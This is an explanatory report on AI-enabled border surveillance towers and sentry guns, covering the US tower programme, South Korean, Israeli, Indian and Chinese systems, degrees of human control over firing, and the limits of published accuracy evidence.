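# Autonomous AI in remote border protection and the accuracy of automated targeting

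## What an automated border guard does and who decides

In automated border guarding, machines do some of the work that people in watchtowers or on patrol used to do: watching a stretch of land, noticing movement, judging what is moving and calling for a response. Most of the machines states use are surveillance towers, which are unarmed and carry cameras, radar or both. A tower counts as autonomous when its software finds and classifies objects without an operator watching the screen. Some states have also built or tried sentry guns, which are fixed weapons that guard an area and use sensors to aim. An operator fires them or, in some designs, they fire automatically.

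According to New York Times reporting that Infobae relayed in *El muro de Trump va más allá del acero* (2026), the United States runs about 350 towers with AI that watch more than a million people in the US and Mexico, older cameras cover areas where another four million live, and the government plans 1,500 more towers. None of this equipment shoots, while the dispute over "killer robots" concerns machines that do. The two subjects are easily confused because towers and guns share most of their machinery and differ only near the end of the chain of functions that leads from the sensor to the response.

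### From a moving figure to a response

Suppose a figure moves at night, 2 km from a border post. Radar usually senses it first. The antenna sends out radio waves, and a body walking towards or away from it shifts the frequency of the echo, so radar can distinguish a walking person from rocks even in the dark. A thermal camera then turns to the spot and records the contrast between the warm body and the colder ground. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol, says that radar senses a moving object, the tower's camera tracks it, and algorithms determine what it is. People chose where to put the tower, but these steps can run without them.

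Detection means the software reports that something is there. A coyote or a bush moving in the wind can produce a signal, just as a person can, so the software scores each signal and reports only those above a threshold. A person sets that threshold, usually long before the signal arrives, and the setting affects both how many people the software misses and how many false alarms it reports.

Classifying an object, or working out what kind of thing it is, takes a more detailed image than detecting it does. For example, a thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a 5-degree field of view covers about 27 cm per pixel at 2 km. A standing adult is then six pixels tall and two wide, which may be enough for detection but is hardly enough to tell a person from a deer. If the camera zooms in to 1 degree, the adult is about 31 pixels tall and nine wide, which gives the software a shape to classify. A face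 is still fewer than three pixels wide.

The software can only choose among the labels its makers gave it. Michael Wagner, an executive at the contractor GDIT, told Defense One (2026) that a supplier had trained its models on border terrain to recognise a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle and a person with a backpack "full of potential contraband". The last label includes a guess, because the camera records only the outside of the backpack. A few months later, in FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border*, Wagner was more modest about GDIT's own towers, saying that they distinguish cars, people, animals and other objects. The company hopes that, with help from human operators, they will eventually also tell whether a person is carrying a weapon or a large backpack. An operator who looks at the image can correct a wrong label, but may never look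 if the software mistakes a group of people for cattle and sends no alert.

Tracking joins successive detections into one path. The software predicts where the figure will be next, points the camera there and, if a ridge hides the figure, tries to resume the same path on the far side. In GDIT's design, another layer of software combines data from several towers into one picture for the command centre. The path shows the figure's speed and heading but not its purpose, since a smuggler and a lost hiker can leave the same line on the map. An operator who knows the local trails may infer more from the path than the software does.

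The software on a tower does not identify people, in the sense of establishing who they are or what status they have. A thermal image taken from 2 km away shows neither citizenship nor a claim to asylum, so somebody has to go there and ask. Agencies and vendors also use "identify" in a much weaker sense, which causes confusion. In its 2024–2028 strategy, quoted by The Intercept (2025), the Border Patrol expects autonomous technology to "detect, identify, and classify potential threats" and then track them. From a distant tower, "identify" can hardly mean more than recognising a kind of object. The wording also labels people as potential threats before anyone has spoken to them.

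Someone must then decide whether the alert needs a response. On the US border with Canada, civilian specialists do much of this work. They watch camera and sensor feeds in a communications centre while also answering agents' radio calls and writing intelligence reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Border Patrol had 88 of these specialists in its northern sectors at the end of fiscal year 2024, compared with 115 authorised positions. Officials in three sectors said that short staffing reduced their ability to monitor the equipment. A specialist can send agents, keep watching, or dismiss the alert if the cause is harmless, such as a cow. A sentry gun can also fire, and designs differ over whether a person or the software makes that decision.

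An unarmed tower can only send an alert, so people in vehicles have to respond. O'Donnell and Guo (2026), in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, begin with José Morales Bernal, who walked through the desert of southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024. He was within range of three towers, and his crossing should have set off a chain of alerts and human responses. In their investigation for MIT Technology Review, they counted more than 1,050 deaths within range of towers between 2015 and early 2026. According to the summary in Uno TV's *EE. UU. gasta miles de millones en vigilancia fronteriza*, the investigation could not establish in each case whether the system missed the person or found them but nobody came in time. In one case, a camera operator saw migrants fall into a river, but help arrived too late.

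### Two meanings of "target"

GDIT's towers track "hundreds of targets" at once, according to FedScoop, but they carry no weapons. Here a target is a person or vehicle that the Border Patrol may want to intercept, whereas in the debate about weapons it means a person or thing to be attacked. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, a human activates an autonomous weapon, which then selects a target using sensor data and predefined characteristics and attacks without anyone's approval. The operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

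Software that draws a box marked "person" around a figure does the same job whether the box goes to a dispatcher's screen or to the motor that turns a gun, but a patrol has a chance to correct a mistake. Agents who drive out to intercept a suspected smuggler and find a shepherd can look at him, ask questions and leave. An attack from 2 km away skips this close-range identification by people, so a detector that is good enough to send out a patrol may not be nearly good enough to aim a weapon.

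### If the operator does nothing

Writers on autonomous weapons describe degrees of human control by a person's place in a decision "loop". The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* gives the example of the Patriot air-defence missile, which can select a target under rules that people wrote but will not engage it until someone presses a button to confirm. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless a person stops it. Phalanx, which defends ships against missiles, can work this way and has an abort button. Under full autonomy, also known as "human out of the loop", the operator plays no part. A mine, for example, explodes without confirmation, and nobody can stop it.

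Official labels classify these weapons differently. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the full definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A gun with a human on the loop is therefore an autonomous weapon in American usage, however closely that person supervises it. The Congressional Research Service points out that these categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the sophistication of the technology.

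Sources use "semi-autonomous" differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* roughly equates it with a human in the loop, while Reitinger's encyclopedia entry *Warfare* uses it for a human on the loop, so the word alone does not show whether the gun needs human approval to fire. US policy does not require a human in the loop, though Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders keep citing such a requirement.

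The question about inaction can be answered only once it is clear which decision the operator might fail to make. *Principles into Practice* illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then finds the aircraft with its own radar and steers itself. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether "the loop" means the decision to launch or the missile's guidance. Sentry guns raise the same difficulty over a longer period. Reitinger imagines a commander who switches on a gun that will engage any moving object in an area, and treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as a matter of degree. The commander has decided to activate the gun, but nobody has decided whether it should fire at a particular figure 2 km away.

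Who decides can also change from one night to the next. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers. Knowing the name of a gun is therefore not enough to tell how much control anyone has over it.

Some writers think the question of whether a person must press a button is too narrow. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define appropriate human judgment for the entire engagement. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that meaningful control requires people who understand how the system reaches its decisions, can intervene effectively and can answer for the result. These are fair points, because a person who presses "confirm" without knowing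 why the system drew a box on the screen has very little control. The narrow question still matters because the answer shows what the machine will do if that person hesitates or falls asleep.

It also gives an odd result for unarmed towers. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* reports that four vendors had passed what CBP calls its "autonomy test" by April 2026, but the towers only watch and send alerts autonomously, and no one comes unless the operator acts. An operator who does nothing leaves a person unharmed when a gun is waiting for approval, but may be the reason a person dies when a tower has detected someone collapsing from thirst.

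### What makes a border remote

Governments and vendors often justify automation by saying that a border is remote. "Remote" can refer to several conditions, which need not occur together.

"Remote" may mean that few people live there. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described long stretches of the border with Canada as "sparsely populated and difficult to patrol". A small population affects who a figure on camera is likely to be and how many bystanders are near. But Infobae reports that tower cameras on the Mexican border also cover schools, playgrounds and back yards. One tower faces the home of Eloisa Cavazos in Mission, Texas, who says it can record when she goes out and who visits.

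"Remote" may also mean that help or enforcement is far away. This can matter less for interception. Forum Together, an immigration advocacy group, argues that rural areas do not need an immediate response because they offer few places to blend into the general population. For people who need rescue, however, delay is dangerous. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) describes a programme, begun in 2017, under which CBP has placed rescue beacons in remote areas. A person in distress presses a button and hears a recorded message that help is on the way, but La Prensa's *Botones de auxilio en el tortuoso camino* reports from Texas that the agents' station is sometimes far off and that some people have gone by the time anyone arrives. Distance also discourages sending someone to check, so decisions depend more on the image.

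Weak communications are a separate problem. GAO found that 28 of 49 Border Patrol stations on the northern border had trouble with their mobile radios, and that poor cellular data limited the use of remote imaging sensors in seven of eight sectors. Vendors address this by running the software on the tower, which can then send a short alert instead of continuous video. Losing the link is more serious for an armed system. A gun that needs approval can no longer fire, but one that fires unless someone stops it becomes fully autonomous, because the order to stop cannot reach it. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive addressed part of this by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost contact not engage targets no operator had selected.

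Hard terrain interferes with sensing. The Yeshiva World's *Trump Administration’s $46 Billion ‘Smart Wall’ Races Ahead On The U.S.-Mexico Border* (2026) reports that the US will use ground sensors and towers instead of a wall along roughly 535 miles of its border with Mexico, where rugged ground already serves as a barrier. Ridges there can also block cameras. Uno TV reports that some towers can see only 10% of the area they supposedly cover, though most of the deaths occurred outside the blind spots. GAO heard that the ground in the north stays frozen for much of the year, so agents cannot move buried sensors or change their batteries.

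### A policed frontier and a military front line

A remote border can be a policed frontier or a military front line. On a policed frontier, such as the one between the US and Mexico, officers enforce immigration and criminal law among residents, travellers and people who may have a right to protection. They stop and question people, and shoot only in exceptional cases. On a military front line, two armed forces face each other, and a different body of law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters.

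Equipment moves between these settings more easily than the rules do. The Avery Review traces the American "virtual border" to the McNamara Line of the Vietnam War, a network of sensors dropped from aircraft to monitor supply routes, with a command centre in Thailand. Soldiers and military hardware can also be deployed at a border when there is no war, and their presence does not by itself make the border a front line or the people there enemies. In 1997 a US Marine shot and killed Esequiel Hernández Jr, an 18-year-old American citizen, at Redford, Texas. The Marshall Project (2026) found an autonomous surveillance tower a few miles down the road from the sign that commemorates him.

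Whether a machine should watch a remote border, or aim at people there, depends on how often it is wrong and what happens when it is. A detector that is rarely wrong may still be unacceptable if each error ends in a shot. A much less accurate one may only send a patrol on some wasted journeys, provided that its errors are false alarms and not people it failed to report.

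## Surveillance towers and sentry guns now in use or on trial

The American towers are the best documented of these machines because auditors report counts, dates and test results to Congress. Most public information about sentry guns comes from their makers, officers presenting their own equipment, and reporters who quote both. It covers how far away a gun can detect and hit targets, but hardly ever how often its software is wrong or whether anyone has let it fire by itself.

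### What the American towers do

In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which CBP belongs, merged four sets of towers into a programme called Integrated Surveillance Towers. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) lists them as Autonomous Surveillance Towers (supplied by the defence company Anduril), Integrated Fixed Towers, the Remote Video Surveillance System, and a version of the video system for the northern border. *Trump’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) describes fixed towers with video, infrared and radar that reach roughly 13 km, and simpler ones with cameras and a spotlight on top. Some towers are mounted on trucks so that agents can move them.

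Some towers in this programme are not autonomous. The older video towers rely on an operator to detect people, and the operator has to be looking at the right screen when somebody walks across it. CBP is making older towers autonomous by adding radars, cameras and power equipment. Counts of American towers differ partly because the New York Times's figure of about 350 covers only towers with AI, while GAO's figure of more than 800 covers every kind.

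The 13 km reach is probably the distance at which radar can detect movement or a camera can detect a truck, and is unlikely to be the distance at which software can recognise a person. At 13 km, the thermal camera in the earlier example, 640 pixels wide and zoomed in to 1 degree, would show an adult about five pixels tall, though a better camera would show more detail.

Newer towers also do more of the analysis on site. Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* describes GDIT's new model, which has longer-range cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and enough computing power to recognise images on the tower. Alerts need so little bandwidth that a satellite link can replace point-to-point microwave links. Solar panels replace diesel generators, which crews have to refuel every couple of days. GDIT is bidding for orders and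 these are its own claims, but the advantages for a remote site are clear. Without continuous video, however, operators are less likely to notice someone the software missed.

Alerts from multiple towers are more useful when shown on a single map. CBP had a separate project to do this, the Common Operating Picture, which DHS has since renamed and placed under the tower programme. Some of the Autonomous Surveillance Towers use Lattice, software that combines data from different systems, and CBP officials told GAO they were optimistic that it could meet this need.

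According to Santana, CBP is also burying fibre-optic cables that sense movement, and AI analyses the data. Magnus McEwen-King, who heads the contractor Sintela, says the cables can follow the land through trees and down river banks, where a tower's line of sight is often blocked. The cables provide no picture, so an agent who doubts an alert needs a camera or a patrol to check it.

### 803 or 830 towers, and 2,300 by 2034

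GAO gives the number of fielded towers as 803 in its summary of the programme and 830 on the next page, without explaining the difference. The lower figure fits its other numbers better, because CBP officials said that 1,497 new towers would join the 803 already standing, which makes exactly 2,300. But GAO calls the total "approximately 2,300", and starting from 830 would give 2,327, which also rounds to 2,300. The difference is probably a typo with two digits swapped, but these totals are not enough to confirm it.

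CBP expects to reach the full number of towers in March 2034. Its earlier, notional target was 350. The new towers, nearly two thirds of the planned total, are long-range autonomous models for coasts and coastal waters. Most of the growth is therefore for detecting boats, although most of the argument about the towers is over people crossing a desert on foot. Detecting a small boat among waves is a different task for radar from following a person among rocks, so good performance on land is weak evidence of good performance at sea.

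Congress has already provided much of the money for the towers. Defense One reports that the 2025 budget law set aside $2.7 billion for surveillance technology on the land and maritime borders, and CBP officials told GAO that they expected about $1 billion from that law for the towers. They said that current plans fully funded all deployments through fiscal year 2028, but that keeping the towers running would take more than they had budgeted. According to Santana, the law also requires CBP to buy only autonomous towers, so it can no longer buy simpler ones that rely on an operator at a screen.

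The orders for 2026 are harder to total. In March, Defense One reported that DHS planned to install AI upgrades in 148 existing towers during the year and add 50 new ones. In July, Santana said 95 additional towers were being deployed. These figures may overlap. The contract terms explain part of the difficulty. According to GAO, CBP signed contracts with three vendors in September 2023 that set neither delivery dates nor quantities, and the vendors compete for each order. Anduril has held a separate contract since 2020. A vendor can therefore hold a contract and announce a new tower without CBP having ordered any.

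GDIT says it aims to recognise weapons and large backpacks, but GAO writes that the programme will not acquire capabilities beyond those in existing tower configurations. If CBP regards weapon recognition as a new capability, the vendor is offering something the programme does not require, and the programme's own tests may never measure how often the software mistakes a walking stick for a rifle.

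### Three performance requirements

DHS judges its large purchases by "key performance parameters", the measures a system has to meet to do its job. CBP set out three for the towers in a November 2021 document: detection, availability (the share of time a tower is in working order) and data transmission (whether the information reaches the command centre). According to GAO, the existing towers meet all three, but testing for future deployments has not begun.

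This is the most official statement on how well the towers work, but GAO does not give the level a tower had to reach on any of the three parameters. A tower could be rated "met" whether the requirement was to detect 70% of walkers or 95%, yet one that only just met the lower requirement would miss six times as many people as one that only just met the higher. None of the parameters is named for classification or false alarms either, though the detection parameter may include them in its detailed wording. If it does not, a tower could pass even if it reported every coyote as a person.

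CBP officials told GAO that the older fixed and video towers had been working more of the time since February 2025 because of spare parts and new equipment. Even a tower that worked 95% of the time would be out of action for about 18 days a year. Better availability is also no evidence of better recognition, since a tower in perfect working order may still misclassify what it detects.

The programme has also run since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document in which DHS commits to a purchase's cost, schedule and performance. CBP officials blamed instructions to buy particular towers and changes in funding. They proposed a baseline based on the final number of towers and the completion date, without the usual affordability analysis. In October 2025 DHS also decided to dissolve the office that supervised major purchases across the department, and in January 2026 its officials could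 not tell GAO how much supervision would remain. By May the department had restored at least one part of the office.

Josh Sewell of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Santana that he wanted "robust evaluation" of the technology. He had in mind a "virtual wall" of radars, sensors and cameras that was over budget, late and technically troubled when DHS cancelled it in 2011. CBP denies that oversight is lacking. The comparison is not entirely fair, since today's towers exist and have passed tests of some kind. But CBP has not published what the towers had to achieve, so those tests cannot yet resolve Sewell's concern.

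### The dispute over South Korea's SGR-A1

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin built for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea. The DMZ is about 250 km long and 4 km wide, with armed forces on both sides. Development of the gun began in 2006. It was reportedly first tested in the DMZ in 2010, and several were reportedly in operation by 2015.

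The SGR-A1 has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. It can spot a target about 3.2 km away by day and 1.6 km away at night. It can then broadcast a spoken warning and recognise gestures of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. Its light machine gun has a range of 800 metres. Samsung's engineers programmed the software to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy, so it does not try to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It only has to recognise people and surrender gestures. Velez-Green gives no figure for how often it does either correctly. An injured person, or one with nothing to drop, might not make the expected movement.

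Sources agree that the gun can find people without help, but disagree about whether it can also shoot without an operator's approval. As evidence of an automatic mode, Velez-Green cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, a university report for the US Office of Naval Research and several news outlets. He also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision. This is weak evidence, because an engineer might say the same about a gun that cannot fire alone.

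Samsung Techwin denied that the gun had an automatic mode. *Popular Science* reported in 2007 that, according to the company, a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 company spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green replies that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad press about killer robots. This is a good reason to give the denials little weight, but it isn't evidence that the mode exists. He concedes that the reports conflict too much for anyone to be sure, and nothing he cites documents the gun firing by itself.

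These ranges suggest that an automatic mode would matter little against one person on foot. On open ground, somebody walking at 5 km/h would take almost half an hour to get from the daytime detection limit to within 800 metres of the gun, or about ten minutes at night. An operator who is awake and has a working link can check the picture several times in that period. The situation is different with a sniper already in range or many attackers at once, and Velez-Green bases his argument for letting the gun fire unless somebody stops it on these cases.

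### Super aEgis II, which customers can have altered

There is better evidence that a second South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, is technically able to fire without a human operator. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, reports that the gun's maker, DoDamm, has sold most of these guns to the South Korean army for the DMZ and others to Persian Gulf states, which use them to guard military facilities. The gun fires 12.7 mm rounds and is usually mounted in a concrete tower. A camera with 35-fold zoom and a thermal sensor can detect a person 3,000 metres away in daylight and 2,200 metres at night. A laser measures the distance, and a loudspeaker can carry a warning 3,000 metres.

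In normal use, one operator in a distant building oversees several guns. When the sensors detect something, often a wild animal, the operator is alerted, checks what it is and decides whether to open fire. But customers can ask for changes to most of the safety features that prevent accidental firing. With those changes, software can both detect a person and fire the gun. According to StrategyPage, DoDamm and the South Korean military tested this automatic mode extensively, and detection out to 3 km "worked during tests". It is unclear whether a gun in this mode has ever shot anyone.

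A Super aEgis II therefore needs an operator's approval only if its owner has set it up that way, and an inspector could not tell this from the outside. StrategyPage's account of the automatic mode is plausible but not independently confirmed. It is the only source for much of this information and names no sources of its own.

This gun's longer range leaves the operator less time. StrategyPage reports that it can hit individual targets at 2,000 metres with its first burst of four or five rounds. At night, a walker comes within that range less than two and a half minutes after the sensors first detect him. An operator does not have to fire at that moment, but an automatic gun might. The first-burst claim covers only how well the gun hits what it aims at. It does not show how often the software aims at the wrong thing, and precise shooting makes such a mistake worse.

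### The gun that failed in 2020

The fullest public record of a remotely operated gun in a real exchange of fire is of a gun that did not work. On the morning of 3 May 2020, North Korean soldiers fired four 14.5 mm rounds at a South Korean guard post in the DMZ. Ten days later, Yang, a reporter for the South Korean newspaper *Asia Business Daily*, reconstructed the response from military accounts.

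The rounds hit the wall at 7:41. Four minutes later everyone at the post was ready for combat, and at 7:51 the deputy commander found three bullet marks. The battalion commander, who was on his way to work, ordered return fire at 7:56. From 8:01 to 8:04, soldiers tried to fire a K-6 heavy machine gun from the command room, using a remote system that lets them stay under cover. The gun did not fire because its firing pin had broken, and three attempts to fix it failed. At 8:13 the regimental commander, who was watching by video, ordered the soldiers to use a lighter K-3, and they fired 15 rounds. After an order from the division commander at 8:18, they fired another 15 rounds from a K-6 by hand.

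United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the Korean armistice, also found that South Korea returned fire 32 minutes after the first shots. It concluded that both sides had violated the armistice, but it could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired deliberately.

StrategyPage identifies the faulty weapon as a Super aEgis II and suggests that its sensors may simply have detected nobody to shoot at. Yang's account is stronger because it relies on military officials and identifies the broken part. Both accounts might describe the same weapon, since the K-6 and the gun on a Super aEgis II both fire 12.7 mm rounds, and one source could mean the gun and the other its mount. But StrategyPage's suggestion about the sensors is hard to reconcile with a broken firing pin.

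The failure is weak evidence for or against AI, because software did not choose a target and better software would not have fixed the broken pin. Most of the delay came from officers and soldiers, who took 20 minutes to report, inspect the damage and pass down an order before anyone tried to fire the gun. The episode does show that a remote gun still depends on people who can reach it. Soldiers at the post could carry another gun into position, but at a site with no garrison, the same broken pin would have left the sector without a weapon until a repair crew arrived.

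Remotely operated guns can also fire by accident. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that on 28 January 2023 a South Korean soldier accidentally fired four rounds near the border from a KR-6, the remotely operated version of the K-6. Ordinary K-6 guns also fired accidentally in April 2025, when the round hit a reinforced door, and again that May. Soldiers normally keep the guns loaded so that they can respond at once. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the corps that guards the western part of the DMZ has since changed its policy on keeping them loaded, apparently to prevent such accidents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who oversee all operations along the border, did not know about the change. If the new policy also covers the remote version, somebody may have to walk to the gun and load it before an operator or a program can fire it. That would be a stronger safeguard than most software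 settings.

### Israel's guns along the Gaza fence

Israel's Sentry Tech is also remote-controlled. The state-owned arms company Rafael developed it, and the Israeli army installed its machine guns in armoured housings along the fence around Gaza. Sensors alert soldiers in a control room, who look at the camera picture, aim the gun and fire it. This keeps a human in the loop, but the guns depend on their cameras, masts and data links, some of which Hamas knocked out with drones on 7 October 2023.

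### Two Indian guns

India has shown or tried two guns for its mountain borders, and the soldier's role is different in each. The Indian Army's engineers developed the first, the Ten AI Weapon System (TAIWS), for the Line of Control, which divides Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir. In *Aero India 2025*, Sengupta (2025) reports seeing it at an arms show in Bangalore. It is a 7.62 mm medium machine gun on a tripod, with an optical camera and a thermal imager. Satellite positioning locates the gun, a magnetometer and an inclinometer measure its direction and tilt, and a laser measures the distance to the target. Software can combine these readings to calculate the target's position.

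Sengupta writes that the system can use AI to track, detect and fire. But Colonel Ashish Dogra, whose corps led the development, said that soldiers operate the gun manually or in a semi-automatic mode that keeps a human in the loop. On his account, the software can find and follow a person, but a soldier decides whether to shoot. Dogra gave 700 metres as the range for detection and identification at night, presumably using "identification" in the weak sense. A medium machine gun on a tripod can shoot at least that far, so a person detected at night is already within range, and the soldier has little time to watch and wait. The army was still working to certify the equipment against dust and water when it exhibited the gun.

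The second gun, Triyam, comes from a private company, Bharat Supply and Support (BSS) Materiel, which markets it as a "detect, decide, destroy" weapon. Mandal reports in *Indian firm conducts autonomous weapon system trials* that BSS tested a prototype with the Indian Army from 30 May to 8 June 2025 in Uttarakhand, near the border with China. The prototype used an Israeli-designed Negev light machine gun. The army supplied 260 rounds and had not committed to buying the system.

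A company spokesperson said that the system weighs 60 kg, that soldiers can carry and assemble it, and that it can guard a bunker unattended for 92 hours on its battery, or much longer with solar charging. A heated jacket protects the battery down to −30°C. These features would help on a high, cold border where every visit is expensive, but the claims come from the maker and concern endurance. Mandal does not report a detection rate, the number of false alarms or a hit rate, or say whether a soldier approved each burst during the trial. The word "decide" in the company's slogan suggests that the system can fire without a soldier's approval.

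A trial of this size could establish little about the system's accuracy, even if the results were public. Suppose each of the 260 rounds had been a separate test and the software had never picked the wrong target. A system that errs slightly more than 1% of the time would still produce that result in about one trial out of twenty. In practice, machine guns fire in bursts, so the number of separate decisions was probably far smaller. Ten days in late spring also cannot show how the sensors perform in a winter storm.

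### A Chinese proposal for disputed islands

In July 2026, researchers at the China Coast Guard Academy and Dalian Maritime University published a plan for robotic defences on South China Sea islands in *Command Control & Simulation*, a journal under a state shipbuilding corporation. They describe a system that China might build and call for tests in real seas, so the article is evidence of interest, not of deployment. In August, news outlets reported that China's coastguard wanted to turn the islands into robotic fortresses. The Star's *Chinese coastguard proposes turning South China Sea isles into robotic fortress* (2026), a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, identifies the journal article as the source of the plan only lower down.

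The proposed system would defend islands and reefs against swarms of cheap drones and uncrewed boats. Aerial drones would search the sky, surface vessels would cover the low-altitude blind spots, and underwater drones would monitor shallow channels and the slopes of reefs. Attacking craft would then face three rings of defence. In the outer ring, drones and fast boats would launch missiles or torpedoes. In the middle ring, electronic warfare would disrupt the attack. Close to the island, armed boats and suicide drones would destroy whatever got through.

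The plan does not cover people crossing a border on foot, so it is a poor guide to how China might police a land border. How it handles communications is more relevant. The researchers want AI chips on each vehicle so that it can assess local conditions and keep operating when the link is weak. The Star does not say who would approve a launch in that situation. If nobody has to, the safety of a fishing boat near a reef would depend on the software distinguishing it from an attacker.

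### The systems side by side

| System | Place | Status | What it does without a human | Who fires | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US autonomous surveillance towers | US borders; coasts planned | In use and expanding | Detects, classifies, tracks and sends alerts | Nobody; unarmed | Detection requirement met by existing towers; level not given |
| SGR-A1 | Korean DMZ | Reportedly in operation by 2015 | Detects people, warns them, recognises surrender gestures | An operator, according to Samsung; other sources say it can fire alone | Ranges only |
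| Super aEgis II | Korean DMZ; Gulf military sites | In use | Detects people and alerts an operator | Normally an operator; software if the customer has the safeguards changed | Ranges and a claim of first-burst hits; no error rate |
| K-6 with remote firing system | Korean DMZ | In use; one failed in 2020 | No automatic targeting reported | An operator in a command room | No figure |
| Sentry Tech | Gaza fence | Deployed; partly disabled on 7 October 2023 | Sensors alert operators | A soldier in a control room | No figure |
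| TAIWS | Intended for the Line of Control | On show in 2025 | Detects and tracks | A soldier | Night range of 700 m; no error rate |
| Triyam | Uttarakhand, near the border with China | Prototype; trial in May and June 2025 | Detects, decides and fires, according to its maker's slogan | Not stated for the trial | No figure |
| Chinese island defence | South China Sea | Research proposal, July 2026 | Would detect drones and boats and assess the threat | Not stated | None; not yet built |

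## The case for replacing guards with machines

Supporters of automated border guards argue that machines can make up for a shortage of soldiers, keep guards out of danger, watch ground that patrols rarely reach and deter attacks. These arguments support different machines. Unarmed towers can save labour and extend coverage, and protecting guards from gunfire requires at most a remote-controlled gun. Only deterrence requires a gun that fires without human approval.

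### South Korea's shortage of soldiers

The manpower argument is easiest to see in South Korea, where the government has announced a plan based on it:

1. South Korea will have too few young men to guard its front line as it does now.
2. AI surveillance can do most of the work of the soldiers who guard it.
3. South Korea should therefore replace most of those soldiers with AI surveillance.

There is good evidence that South Korea is short of troops. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that its active-duty force shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, and that the number of men eligible for conscription could fall to 100,000 a year by 2045. On 7 April 2026 Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said that the country had 220,000 conscripts in 2025 and would have about 160,000 in the coming years. According to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop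 shortage* (2026), he based this on 118,000 newborns in 2023. That is about half of all births that year, so it presumably counts only boys, who will turn 18 in 2041. A yearly intake cannot exceed the number of boys, so the 160,000 probably includes all conscripts serving at one time.

Ahn plans to cut the number of guards on the general outpost line, which follows the fence south of the DMZ, from 22,000 to about 6,000. In a post quoted in TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*, he said the reduction would come in phases, with a target of 2040. The cut is part of a wider reform the ministry hoped the president would approve in the second half of 2026. Conscription would remain, but the Coast Guard would take over coastal surveillance and private firms would guard more rear bases. The ministry also wants about 50,000 technical non-commissioned officers who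 can operate advanced weapons.

Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, reports that front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division already use AI to analyse surveillance footage. The army's 5th Corps also plans to test largely unmanned guard posts with drones and remote-controlled guns, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. The military is rebuilding posts that it demolished under a 2018 agreement with North Korea. These posts are inside the DMZ, whereas the 22,000 guards serve along the fence behind it. The pilot may therefore show whether machines can hold an exposed position, but it won't show whether 6,000 soldiers can guard the whole line.

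The planned cut would reduce the number of soldiers needed by 16,000, just over a quarter of the expected fall of 60,000 in conscripts. The machines need people to run and repair them, and a technician costs more than a conscript. The ministry expects to pay staff sergeants about 40 million won ($27,000) a year. In the United States, CBP wrote in 2022 that it expected autonomous equipment to reduce the number of people needed to monitor surveillance systems, but Defense One reports, citing several GAO reports, that DHS staffing has not kept up with the growth in sensors. Software can reduce the hours people spend watching screens but increase the number of alerts they have to answer.

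The strongest objection is that guards also stop people, which surveillance cannot do. Spread evenly along 250 km, 22,000 soldiers would provide 88 per kilometre. A force of 6,000 would provide 24, or eight if a third were on duty at any time. Ahn proposes relying more on mobile response units, which would have to reach intruders before they broke through.

### The Gaza fence as a test

In the newspaper column *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential*, Koo (2026) argues against rushing the South Korean plan and cites the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as a warning. Koo writes that Israel had relied on a fence lined with highly sensitive sensors and moved many of its guards to the West Bank. The attackers killed more than 1,000 Israelis and disabled some of the equipment that the remote-controlled guns needed, just when the few remaining soldiers most depended on it.

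In February 2025, the Israeli military published the findings of its own inquiry, which concluded that the military had failed to protect civilians, misjudged Hamas's intentions and underestimated its capabilities. More accurate cameras would not have corrected those judgements. Guards posted along the whole fence might also have been surprised, though more soldiers would have been there to respond. Gaza therefore does not clearly show whether sensors can replace guards, because the sensors failed when there were also too few troops and commanders had misjudged the threat.

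It is better evidence of the danger of depending on shared equipment. Suppose ten posts each have an independent 5% chance of being blind on a given night. The chance that all ten are blind at once is about one in ten trillion. If all ten depend on one data link that fails on 5% of nights, they are all blind one night in twenty. An enemy who looks for that link makes a failure more likely. Choi raises the same concern about South Korea's networked systems, where losing one hub could paralyse command and control.

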